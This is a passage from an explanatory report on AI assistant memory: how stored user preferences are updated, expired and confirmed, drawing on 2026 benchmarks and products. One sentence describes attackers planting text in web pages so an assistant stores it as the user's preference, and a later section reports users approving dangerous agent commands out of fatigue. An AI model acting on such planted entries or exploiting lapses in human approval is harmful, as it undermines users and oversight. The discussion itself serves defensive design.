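Role-play is another source of mistaken entries. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could keep fiction apart from facts about the user. For example, if a middle-aged professional had once played a student, the student's details shouldn't appear in the professional's CV. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 83.6% of these tests and GPT-4.1-mini passed 26.0%. All seven memory systems tried with GPT-4.1-mini lowered its score, to between 14.4% and 22.4%.

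### What each way of updating loses

Suppose the system has decided to store the September correction. It can do so in several ways.

| Operation | What the memory then holds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Both corrections, side by side | Any indication of which one applies now |
| Overwrite | Only the September correction | The March rule, which may still be valid |
| Version with dates | The March rule, marked as ended in September, and the new rule | The reason for the change, and the possibility that both rules hold |
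| Link to the source message | The current rule, with pointers to both conversations | Very little, as long as the conversations still exist |

If the assistant appends a new correction and keeps the old one, the model has to resolve the conflict each time it writes, and the result may differ from one email to the next. A search may also retrieve only one of the two corrections, in which case the conflict doesn't appear in the model's context.

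Dates help only if they record when the preference changed. If the user mentions in September that Dana has enjoyed emojis since June, an entry dated September is three months late. The system would also be wrong to mark the March rule as ended if the September message was only an exception, because the rule would still hold.

A link to the source lets the system reopen the September conversation and find that the draft was a chat message. Rereading takes time and computing power, and the link is useless once the user deletes the conversation.

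A system also needs a way to narrow a rule or attach an exception, as TellOnce does when it reconciles a new correction with its library. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested this with simulated users who held two valid preferences for different settings. The paper's system, also called CAPTURE, narrowed the older preference in 71% of cases. A system that kept dated versions but wasn't built to narrow an entry did so in 4%.

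Having the right operations doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. In another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, a model received a user's stored memories and a new conversation, and had to keep, modify or add to the memories. The score was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's updated memories that were correct and R is the share of the correct memories that it produced. GPT-5.2 scored 0.779, Gemini 3 Flash 0.769, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.754 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.621.

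Xiao and colleagues conclude that updating has reached a ceiling even in the strongest models. Part of that ceiling may be disagreement about the right answer, since two human annotators scored only 0.844 against each other. The test is also less realistic than the real user conversations it builds on, because GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations that called for an update, though people then checked them. Models had no option to delete a memory, so the test provides little evidence about how they handle mistaken entries.

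### Changes the user never states

A preference can go out of date without the user correcting the assistant again. The user might mention in August that they have joined a games studio, where people are much less formal, and say nothing about emojis. The March rule may then no longer apply, although no stored entry contradicts it.

HorizonBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that includes the 13-week study of real people's preferences, tests this situation with 360 simulated users. A program gives each user a set of preferences, linked so that one event can change several of them. When an event changes a user's preferences, the program generates a short conversation that mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them. At least 30 days after a preference last came up, the model has to choose among five replies.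 Only one fits what the user now wants. If the preference has changed, one of the other replies usually fits the old preference.

In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup in September asks for stories and vivid imagery. By November, after several upheavals, the program has changed the owner's preference to step-by-step plans. In December the owner is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives three steps, while the reply based on the outdated preference tells a story. But the owner might well want steps before a debate and still want stories after a breakup, which would be a difference in scope rather than a change in preference.

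In the program, an event changes a user's preferences 15% of the time, close to the 17.5% found in the human study. The human study's figure counts ratings that moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and it depends heavily on that threshold. It rises to 45.7% at two points and falls to 6.6% at four. It also includes any changes that would have happened without the event. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other groups' preferences may change at different rates.

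The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, about 9% of the candidates.

All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed than when it had not, but the average difference was small (25.1% against 27.9%), so most of the difficulty had other causes. Li and colleagues emphasize the error of choosing the reply that fits the old preference. This made up 29.2% of wrong answers, when an even spread over the four wrong replies would give 25%. However, almost all of the excess came from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. For the other two generators it was 25.7% and 24.6%. The evidence that models generally keep applying old preferences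 is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

A smaller test with two newer models isolates the problem better. It used 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
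| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so they weren't causing the models' failures. Stating the change in preference helped a great deal, which suggests that the models often failed to infer it. Some questions may also lack a clear answer. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference on 87% of the questions.

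Searching the history with a standard keyword search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a new job has little in common with a question about emojis, so a system that waits until the next email to search will probably miss that conversation. It might do better to check which stored preferences may no longer hold when the user mentions the new job.

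### A rewritten summary against retrieved records

In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of memory in agents that ordered food, booked travel and did similar tasks for 56 simulated users. The users' preferences appeared, changed or disappeared between tasks. In one version, the model rewrote a summary of the user after each new batch of chats and orders, and the agent saw the whole summary. In the other, the system stored the raw records in pieces and loaded up to eight pieces that resembled the current request.

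A case study of one user clearly favours the summary. The user had long wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. In the spring the user gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes, and in the summer came to love durian. In September the user asked for a Cantonese dessert soup. Two shops sold the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0.

The agent chose the right shop when it used the summary, which included the rating rule. When it used search instead, it found records about durian but not the rule, so it ordered from the shop rated 4.0. The search also returned a spicy Sichuan order from 2023, while the summary stated that the user had stopped eating spicy food. Over this user's 20 tasks, the agent scored 18 percentage points higher with the summary than with search.

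The lead was much smaller across the whole benchmark. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that some of the models completed, with the percentage they completed in all four attempts in brackets.

| Model | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 (33.7) | 45.4 (25.9) | 43.0 (29.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 47.2 (29.5) | 44.9 (25.5) | 43.0 (27.1) |
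| GPT-5 | 44.1 (22.6) | 42.1 (20.4) | 41.0 (23.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 (10.9) | 37.8 (13.8) | 32.0 (10.9) |
| o4-mini | 21.0 (4.7) | 27.0 (7.3) | 26.1 (9.1) |

Chen and colleagues tested 27 model versions, counting those with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. The summary had the higher average in 23 of them, but its mean lead was only 1.7 points. Retrieved records gave more consistent results, and 25 of the 27 versions completed more tasks in all four attempts with them than with the summary. This may be because the model can write a different summary each time, while the search always returns the same records.

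Despite the summary's success, the VitaBench 2.0 results partly fit the evidence that rewriting does harm. In the experiments on memory drift, notes became less accurate with repeated updates, and in HorizonBench models did worse with their own notes than with the conversations. In VitaBench 2.0, the six versions that did best with the full history all did worse with a summary, while many weaker ones improved, probably because a summary is easier to use than years of records.

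In the case study, too, the agent with the full history chose the right shop. The summary did better than a search that had missed the rule, but a short list of rules that the agent always saw could have done the same. The case does show that a system needs some way to keep outdated records from coming back, such as rewriting or leaving superseded versions out of the search. Neither method guarantees that the agent will follow the user's preferences. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the correct preferences, the DeepSeek and Claude models averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%.

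### False updates and missed changes

A system that updates its memory readily will sometimes record changes that never happened, and a cautious one will miss real changes. Hossain and colleagues measured both errors with simulated users. To test for false updates, they included sarcasm, typos and weak hints that didn't reflect a change in preference. The second column of figures gives the share of real changes that the assistant's replies didn't follow.

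| Memory system | False updates | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 31.5% | 26.6% |
| Static summary | 25.4% | 37.2% |
| Retrieval that favours recent entries | 41.2% | 14.3% |
| Dated versions, with the newest in force | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Changes accepted only from the user's own messages | 19.6% | 25.9% |
| CAPTURE | 8.9% | 16.5% |

Favouring recent entries caught the most real changes but produced the most false ones. The false-update rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, since these remarks were chosen to mislead. Some of the missed changes were stored but not followed. CAPTURE, for instance, stored 88.2% of the real changes but followed only 83.5%.

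When a new statement might affect a preference, CAPTURE chooses one of six actions. It can keep, narrow or replace the existing entry, add a new one, hold the statement back for more evidence, or ask the user. A statement held back can't influence replies, and CAPTURE drops it if nothing supports it within two weeks.

Bayes' rule shows why waiting can help. Suppose that after the September message there is a 30% chance that the user has changed their mind and a 70% chance that it was an exception. The assistant leaves emojis out of the next routine email to Dana. A user who had changed their mind might ask for one with probability 0.5, and a user who had made an exception with probability 0.02 (all of these numbers are invented). If the user does ask, the probability of a change of mind rises to

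(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

If the user doesn't ask, it falls to about 0.18. One more email gives the system a lot of information, but a user who really has changed their mind has to correct the assistant twice.

CAPTURE overwrites a preference classified as lasting only after messages in two separate sessions, or three messages in one session, support the change. That is reasonable for a passing remark that a draft sounds cold, but it would be irritating after an explicit instruction such as "From now on, emojis to Dana are fine", which needs little confirmation.

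Much of CAPTURE's advantage came from training on labelled examples of each kind of update. A simpler model with the same training had a false-update rate of 12.4% and missed 17.9% of changes. The researchers also replayed the conversations of 40 real people, recorded over two to three weeks. CAPTURE's replies won 67.5% of comparisons against an assistant with no memory, while replies from the system with dated versions won 63.0%. This suggests that CAPTURE's advantage isn't only a result of testing on simulated users, though two to three weeks is a short time for preferences to change.

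Some false entries come from attackers, who may plant a statement in a web page or shared document so that the assistant will store it as the user's preference. Recording where each entry came from helps catch these, but it helps less when the user has pasted the text into the conversation, as with the colleague's comment about Dana's email.

### Which instruction wins

Some conflicts will remain when a system writes a reply, however carefully it updates its memory. A precedence order resolves them for that reply, but it doesn't determine what the memory should hold afterwards.

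OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a tutorial for developers, builds a travel assistant that ranks the user's latest input above notes from the current session, and those notes above lasting defaults. A user who usually wants an aisle seat might say, "I prefer window seat this time for the red eye flight." The assistant books the window seat and stores the request as a session note. When the session ends, a separate step decides which notes to make lasting, and OpenAI calls this the most error-prone stage of the process.

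In the example, "this time" suggests an exception, but the user may want a window seat on every overnight flight to sleep. In that case, a system that discards the note will make the user ask again on the next overnight flight, while one that stores "prefers window seats" will choose the wrong seat on every daytime flight.

Qwen-Audio-Agent's memory design ranks preferences by the kind of evidence behind them. The current request comes first, then preferences the user has stated, then those the system has inferred. An inferred preference can't return once the user has rejected it. Suppose the user leaves a few emojis in work emails over the summer, and the system infers that the user likes emojis in work emails. The rule from March still applies to emails to Dana, because the user stated it. In OpenAI's order, both preferences would be lasting defaults, so the order alone wouldn't settle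 the conflict.

If a user deletes "User dislikes emojis" but the old conversations remain, the system may infer the same preference from them the next time it updates its memory. Barring the system from saving rejected preferences again prevents this. Ranking stated rules above behaviour can also lead to mistakes. If a user stated a rule years ago and has ignored it ever since, their behaviour is better evidence of what they want.

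Both orders put the current request first, which is right for the email the user is working on. Applying "latest wins" to stored entries as well can cause mistakes. Suppose the September message was about Dana's award, and in October the assistant writes to Dana about a late invoice. The September correction is newer, so the assistant adds an emoji, although the user never wanted one in that kind of email. The system should use dates to choose between corrections only after checking that both came from the user and cover the same situation.

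## Letting stored preferences expire

Dates and a precedence order help only when the memory holds two entries on the same subject. If the user has stopped caring about emojis but never said so, the March rule is the only entry about them, and the assistant will keep following it. A system can avoid this by letting entries expire in one of four ways.

| Mechanism | When "No emojis in emails to my boss" stops applying | What can go wrong |
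|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | A set time after the system stored it | The user has to repeat a correction that still holds |
| Decay with disuse | After it has gone unused for long enough | The rule disappears while the boss is on leave |
| Expiry tied to an event | When something happens, such as the user changing jobs | The system never learns of the event |
| Rechecking before use | When the entry no longer matches its source | The source doesn't show what the user wants now |

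The system can stop applying an expired entry but archive it instead of deleting it, and restore it if the user turns out to want it.

### Why disuse is poor evidence

GitHub has used the first two mechanisms in Copilot, its coding assistant. When GitHub (2026) released a preview of Copilot's memory in January, every entry expired after 28 days. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot now deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses the entry.

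Decay with disuse is an older idea. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, adapted it from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on how people forget. They gave each memory a retention score

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the memory last came up and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each time the memory comes up in conversation, the system adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, so the memory fades more slowly from then on. If t is in days, a memory that never comes up again has a score of 0.37 after one day and 0.001 after a week. One that has come up five times still has a score of 0.31 a week later.

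Zhong and colleagues called this model "exploratory and highly simplified". They designed it for a companion chatbot, which they thought would seem more natural if it forgot things as people do, but a user who corrects an assistant wants it to remember the correction. Their simulated conversations also covered only ten days, too short to show what happens to a preference that comes up twice a year.

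An allergy is that kind of preference. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy mentions it twice a year on average, at random times. The chance of hearing nothing for six months is then e⁻¹, or 37%, even though the allergy hasn't changed. If there was a 3% chance that the user would outgrow it in that time (both numbers are invented), Bayes' rule gives

P(outgrown | silence) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.37) ≈ 0.08

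The allergy is still 92% likely to be there, but its score on the forgetting curve is practically zero.

A user may also stop repeating a correction because the assistant is following it. Someone who no longer finds emojis in emails to the boss has no reason to mention them. Copilot's rule avoids this problem by counting the assistant's uses of an entry, but this can preserve bad entries. The overbroad summary "User dislikes emojis" seems relevant to almost every message, so the assistant would renew the entry each time it wrongly applied it. The accurate rule about the boss could expire while the boss is on a five-week holiday.

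### How long to keep an entry

A simple calculation shows what a lifetime should depend on. Suppose a preference lapses at a constant rate r per month, so the chance that it still holds after t months is e^(−rt). Applying it correctly gains b, applying it wrongly costs c, and leaving it out counts as zero. The expected value of applying it is

b × e^(−rt) − c × (1 − e^(−rt))

This stays positive until

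t = (1/r) ln(1 + b/c)

For example, if b = 1 and c = 3, a wrong use does three times as much harm as a correct use does good. The assistant should then apply the preference as long as it is at least 75% likely to hold, which is about 6 months if r = 0.05 and about 58 months if r = 0.005.

A single lifetime for all entries will therefore be wrong for many of them. With the same b and c, 28 days would suit an entry with a 27% chance of lapsing each month. That lifetime might be reasonable for a note about code that several people are rewriting, but it seems much too short for most people's email preferences. The human study in HorizonBench gives only a rough idea of r for corrections.

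A system can also learn about r from how long a preference has lasted. Suppose half of all preferences lapse at the faster rate and half at the slower one. After 24 months, 30% of the faster group and 89% of the slower group still hold. If the user shows at that point that a preference still holds, the chance that it belongs to the slower group rises from 50% to 75%, and the system should keep it for longer than a new one. This gives some support to MemoryBank's rule of strengthening a memory each time it comes up. But the evidence has to come from the user, because the assistant's use of an entry doesn't show that the user still agrees with it.

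### When forgetting costs more than wrong use

For an allergy, by contrast, forgetting is the worse error. It could put the user in hospital, while wrongly remembering the allergy means they avoid peanuts unnecessarily. With b = 100, c = 1 and r = 0.005, the formula gives a lifetime of about 77 years, so the entry should never expire on its own. Neither should "ask me before you send anything", because an assistant that forgot it could do a lot of damage in one afternoon.

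The emoji rule is less clear. If the user reads every draft, forgetting the rule wastes only the few seconds it takes to delete an emoji, but if an agent sends the emails by itself, the boss sees the emoji first. Wrongly keeping the rule makes each email only slightly plainer than the user would like, but the user may never notice, so the mistake can go on for years. An unwanted emoji is visible, so that mistake tends to end after one or two emails. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats each use separately. This is a reason to set c higher for an entry that affects many messages, such as "User dislikes emojis", than for the narrow rule.

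### Checking an entry against its source

Copilot also checks entries regardless of their age. It stores each fact about a software project with citations to the supporting code. Before using a fact, it compares the citations with the current code and uses only facts that pass. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents consistently found the contradictions.

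Preferences are harder to check. Copilot also stores them with citations, which may include the user's own words, but GitHub says only that Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies. Copilot could reread the user's sentence from March to catch a summary that was too broad, but that wouldn't show whether the user has since changed their mind.

Some facts behind a preference do have a source outside the conversation. *No emojis in emails to my boss* depends on who the boss is, and an assistant with access to the company directory could look that up before each email. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) deals with applications whose data changes without any message to the agent. A search for similar text keeps returning notes that match the request well, even though the facts behind them have changed. A system could store "Dana is the user's boss" separately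 from the rule and recheck only that part. If Dana has left, the check would show that the situation has changed, but not whether the user wants the same rule for the new boss.

### How ChatGPT's memory deals with time

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three versions. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of notes that the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that builds memories from the user's past chats. This version supplemented the saved list but wasn't good enough to replace it.

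The third version, Dreaming V3, began rolling out in June 2026 and works without the list. It rewrites entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore when it uses the outdated memory, but places near the user's home when it uses the updated one.

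OpenAI scored the versions of ChatGPT's memory on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of the results. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Preference following rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026. Chaudhary's *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* gives 55.3% for the 2025 version. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, the largest gain of the three over that year.

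These scores compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rewriting old entries. OpenAI's examples of staying current are also dated events, such as a trip or a birthday party next Saturday, which a system can update by checking the date. The date doesn't show when the user stops minding emojis in emails to Dana, so a system that updates every trip correctly could still apply the March rule for years. OpenAI's example for preferences, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas, tests whether ChatGPT follows a preference that still holds, not whether it recognizes one that has lapsed.

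Some changes fall between these two cases. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's explanation that saved memories could contradict each other, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The assistant should adjust this week's training plan for the injury but keep the marathon entry, because the user may well still intend to run the race.

Automatic updating also makes it harder for a user to guarantee that an entry will last. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a user complains that memories can't be pinned as permanent, so the system may revise or drop them. This is only one complaint, but it matters for entries like the allergy, where forgetting does far more harm than wrong use. There are partial remedies. Thurrott reports that custom instructions still work, so a user could put an allergy there,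 where background updates wouldn't affect it. Thurrott also reports that turning off the new system brings back the old saved memories.

### Events that silently end a preference

A correction sometimes includes a hint about when it will lapse. The user who wrote in March that the boss was new and "I don't know her sense of humour yet" gave a reason that will stop applying once they know each other better. A system could store that as a condition for expiry, but it would then have to recognize that the condition had been met from a remark such as "Dana had us all laughing at lunch again".

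Chao, Bai and colleagues (*STALE*, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of inference. They wrote 400 cases in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up the utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the effect is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg, which rules out cycling for now.

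The researchers hid the two conversations in a long history of unrelated ones and asked three questions about each case. A direct question asked whether the old memory still held. A misleading question assumed it did, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute plan, that mentioned neither fact. The table shows the percentage of answers that took the change into account, averaged over both kinds of case.

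| System | Direct question | Misleading question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model, usually recognized an outdated memory when asked directly, but it did much worse when the question assumed that the memory was still true. It also had more trouble with indirect effects, scoring 92% on direct questions when both remarks concerned the same thing and 69% when they didn't.

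LightMem did best of the five existing memory systems, but it rarely flagged outdated entries even when it retrieved them. When the new remark arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for updating.

When CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, stores new information, it looks for existing entries that the information could affect, including entries on related subjects, since a broken leg affects commuting as well as health. It then keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown. When the assistant later writes an answer, it treats only the active entries as current facts.

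Most of CUPMEM's lead comes from the misleading questions. On ordinary requests it scored 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it ran on a much weaker model. The ordinary-request score is the most relevant one for corrections, because a user who wants an email to Dana just asks for the email.

The benchmark also treats some uncertain inferences as settled. In one case, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot, and the correct answer is that they no longer live there, though they might be on holiday in Arizona. All 400 cases contain a real change, so the scores don't show how often a system would discard a memory that still holds. *PACMI* (2026) covers this better. Each of its 100 cases has a chain of three memories, each supporting the next, plus a related memory that is still valid and another that only looks similar. A system has to retire the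 outdated memories and leave the valid one alone.

### Keeping expired entries out of the way

Once a system has identified an entry as out of date, it also has to stop the entry from influencing answers. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. On 468 test questions about the current facts, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. The old and new versions both named the athlete, so similarity was a poor way to choose between them.

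Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of correct first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. However, the old version usually stayed in the context beside the new one, where it could still mislead the model. Murshed compared a system that kept all the old versions with one that overwrote them. Both systems put the same statement first for every question. When the entries had no visible dates, the two models that read the results were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate with the old versions present.

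Overwriting works only if the system recognizes that two entries are about the same thing. When later statements used a short form such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the accuracy of a system that matched entries by similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. A user's corrections can cause the same problem, since "Dana", "my boss" and "my manager" may all refer to one person. Preferences are also harder to overwrite correctly than these facts, because two different preferences about emojis can both hold, each in its own scope.

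Marking an entry as expired and keeping it in an archive is safer than overwriting it, because the system can undo a mistaken match. The search then has to take the mark into account. In Murshed's tests, the memory system Graphiti marked outdated entries correctly when it stored new ones, but its default search ignored the marks. An archive also helps when a change is temporary. The user with the broken leg will probably want to cycle to work again in a few months, and the assistant can then restore the old entry instead of learning the preference again.

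## Asking the user to confirm

An archive lets a system undo a wrong guess about a preference, but the user could often have settled the question in a few seconds. A system might ask at any of four points.

| Moment | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| When saving | "Should I leave emojis out of all work email, or only emails to your boss?" | The user still remembers why they complained | The doubtful case may never come up |
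| When applying | "This goes to the whole team, with Dana copied in. Leave out the emoji?" | The user can look at a real draft | An agent working overnight has nobody to ask |
| When two entries conflict | "In March you wanted no emojis to Dana. Has that changed, or is this email an exception?" | One answer settles both entries | The user has to recall the older correction |
| When an entry is old | "You asked for this two years ago. Is it still right?" | It can catch a change the user never mentioned | If nothing has changed, the question was wasted |

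The alternative is a memory page, where users can review what the system has stored. This doesn't interrupt them, but they have to remember to open the page, and they judge entries long after the conversations that produced them.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the system has picked the likeliest reading of a correction. Let n be the number of times it expects to use the entry, p the chance that the reading is wrong, c the cost of each error and a the cost of interrupting the user. The system should ask if

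n × p × c > a

For example, let p = 0.3, c = 1 and a = 2. With 20 expected uses, the expected loss from not asking is 6, which is more than a, so the system should ask. With 3 expected uses, the expected loss is only 0.9, so the system should use its best guess. The break-even point is about 7 uses.

Only uses where the readings lead to different results should count towards n. Every plausible reading of "No emojis in emails to my boss" rules out an emoji in an email to the boss, so those emails don't count. Instead, n depends on how often the user writes to colleagues and friends.

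The rule also assumes that errors go uncorrected. Suppose instead that the user notices each error with probability d and then fixes the entry. A wrong reading then causes, on average,

(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

errors over n uses. With d = 0.5 and n = 20, that is about 2 errors, and the expected cost of not asking falls from 6 to 0.6, plus the effort of making the correction. With d = 0.05 it is about 12.8 errors and the cost is 3.8, so the question is still worthwhile. Since users are less likely to notice omissions, a system should be quicker to ask when a wrong reading would make it leave things out.

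*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. Illingworth, a researcher, had told an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear as preprints and white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out without any visible error. Asking Illingworth to confirm the instruction when it was written wouldn't have helped, because it was clear then, but asking again once the entry was old might have.

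When the system asks also affects how much it burdens the user. Asking when a preference is saved always imposes the burden *a*, which is 2 here. If the system waits for the first doubtful email, it imposes that burden only if such an email arrives. With a 40% chance of that, waiting lowers the average burden from 2 to 0.8. Waiting is therefore often better when the user will be there to answer.

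Finally, the rule depends on the system estimating accurately how likely it is to be wrong, and on the user reading the question and answering it correctly, but neither is safe to assume.

### Questions before acting and feedback afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests questions before the agent acts and feedback afterward, separately and together. The system, PAHF, keeps short notes about each user and searches them before every task. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks one question, such as "Which drink do you prefer?", and stores the answer before it acts. If the user then objects to what it did ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), it stores the correction too.

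Questions and objections lead to the same kind of memory update. A model checks whether the user's words contain personal information and discards remarks like "Thank you". It condenses the rest into a note and finds the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model replaces the old note with a merged one. Otherwise, it adds the new note separately. Merging carries the same risk as other repeated rewriting.

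Liang and colleagues illustrate the process with a user called Kate. On the first day the agent asks which drink Kate prefers and stores "Coke". On the second day the agent brings Coke when Kate is sleepy, and Kate explains that tea is better at such times. On the third day the agent brings tea, but Kate has switched to coffee. The first question was sensible but revealed only Kate's usual choice. Similarly, asking about an email to the boss can get a correct answer for that email without showing when else the preference applies.

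In one set of tests, 40 simulated users asked a household robot, described in text, to fetch things or put them away. In another, 20 simulated users asked an agent to pick one of three products or buy nothing. The agents first learned with feedback, then did new tasks without it. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both stages. The table gives the percentage of test tasks the agents got right.

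| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Feedback only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and feedback | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as scores from after the change, but its tables place them before it.)

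In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note on a subject, it treated requests on that subject as unambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept applying the old preference. A system that follows the rule above would make the same mistake if it set p close to zero for every stored entry. It needs another trigger for asking, such as the age of the entry.

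The shopping results are less discouraging. The question-only agent improved after the change, though it stayed 11 points behind the agent that learned only from feedback. It may have improved because each product had several features, which left more gaps in the agent's notes to ask about.

Adding questions to feedback raised final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the differences in the robot results are small enough to be due to chance. Questions helped more at the start of learning, when an agent without them had to make a mistake before it could learn anything. This early benefit matters most for an agent that sends emails without review.

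The pattern in the robot tasks was similar when the researchers used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the agent. The feedback-only agent scored 81.3% before the change and 77.1% after, and adding questions raised these scores to 82.3% and 78.8%. The question-only agent again scored lower than the agent without memory. Storing the notes in a different kind of database made little difference.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for combining the two. Suppose that a fraction γ of T tasks is ambiguous and that the user's preferences change K times. On each ambiguous task the agent asks q questions, each with m answers that divide up the possibilities evenly. It also updates its memory after the first error following each change. The expected number of errors is then at most

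K + γT / m^q

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 20 of them ambiguous, and three changes, and the assistant asks one four-way question per ambiguous task. This gives 3 + 20/4 = 8 errors. Without feedback, even a single change can cause errors in proportion to the total number of tasks.

The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that each objection reveals the right action. The simulated users were nearly as helpful. They answered the agent's questions and objected to every mistake. Real users overlook errors, especially omissions, or put up with them, so the study probably overstates how well an assistant can do by waiting for complaints.

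### How repeated questions lose their value

Coding agents ask users for confirmation far more often than memory systems do. They request permission before running a command or changing a file, which leads to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment the company ran with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt during the session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

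Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful. This explains the decline within sessions less convincingly, since the stakes were low from the start. The decline also fits earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to warnings the more they see.

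Asking is less useful when users are inattentive. If the user notices a wrong reading with probability r, a question prevents an expected loss of only n × p × c × r, which is 6r in the example with 20 uses. If users caught wrong readings as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands early in a session, the question would prevent a loss of about 1 but cause a loss of 2. A question about emojis is easier to understand than a shell command, so r should be higher, but r would probably still fall if the assistant asked about every correction.

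A careless "yes" can also make the memory worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than preference. If a system ranks stated preferences above inferred ones, a habitual click would give the system's guess the higher rank, and later evidence from the user's behaviour would count for less.

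However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but kept supervising the agent, interrupting it more often as well. Such users might prefer an assistant that asks few questions about their preferences and lets them step in easily.

### What enters memory without a question

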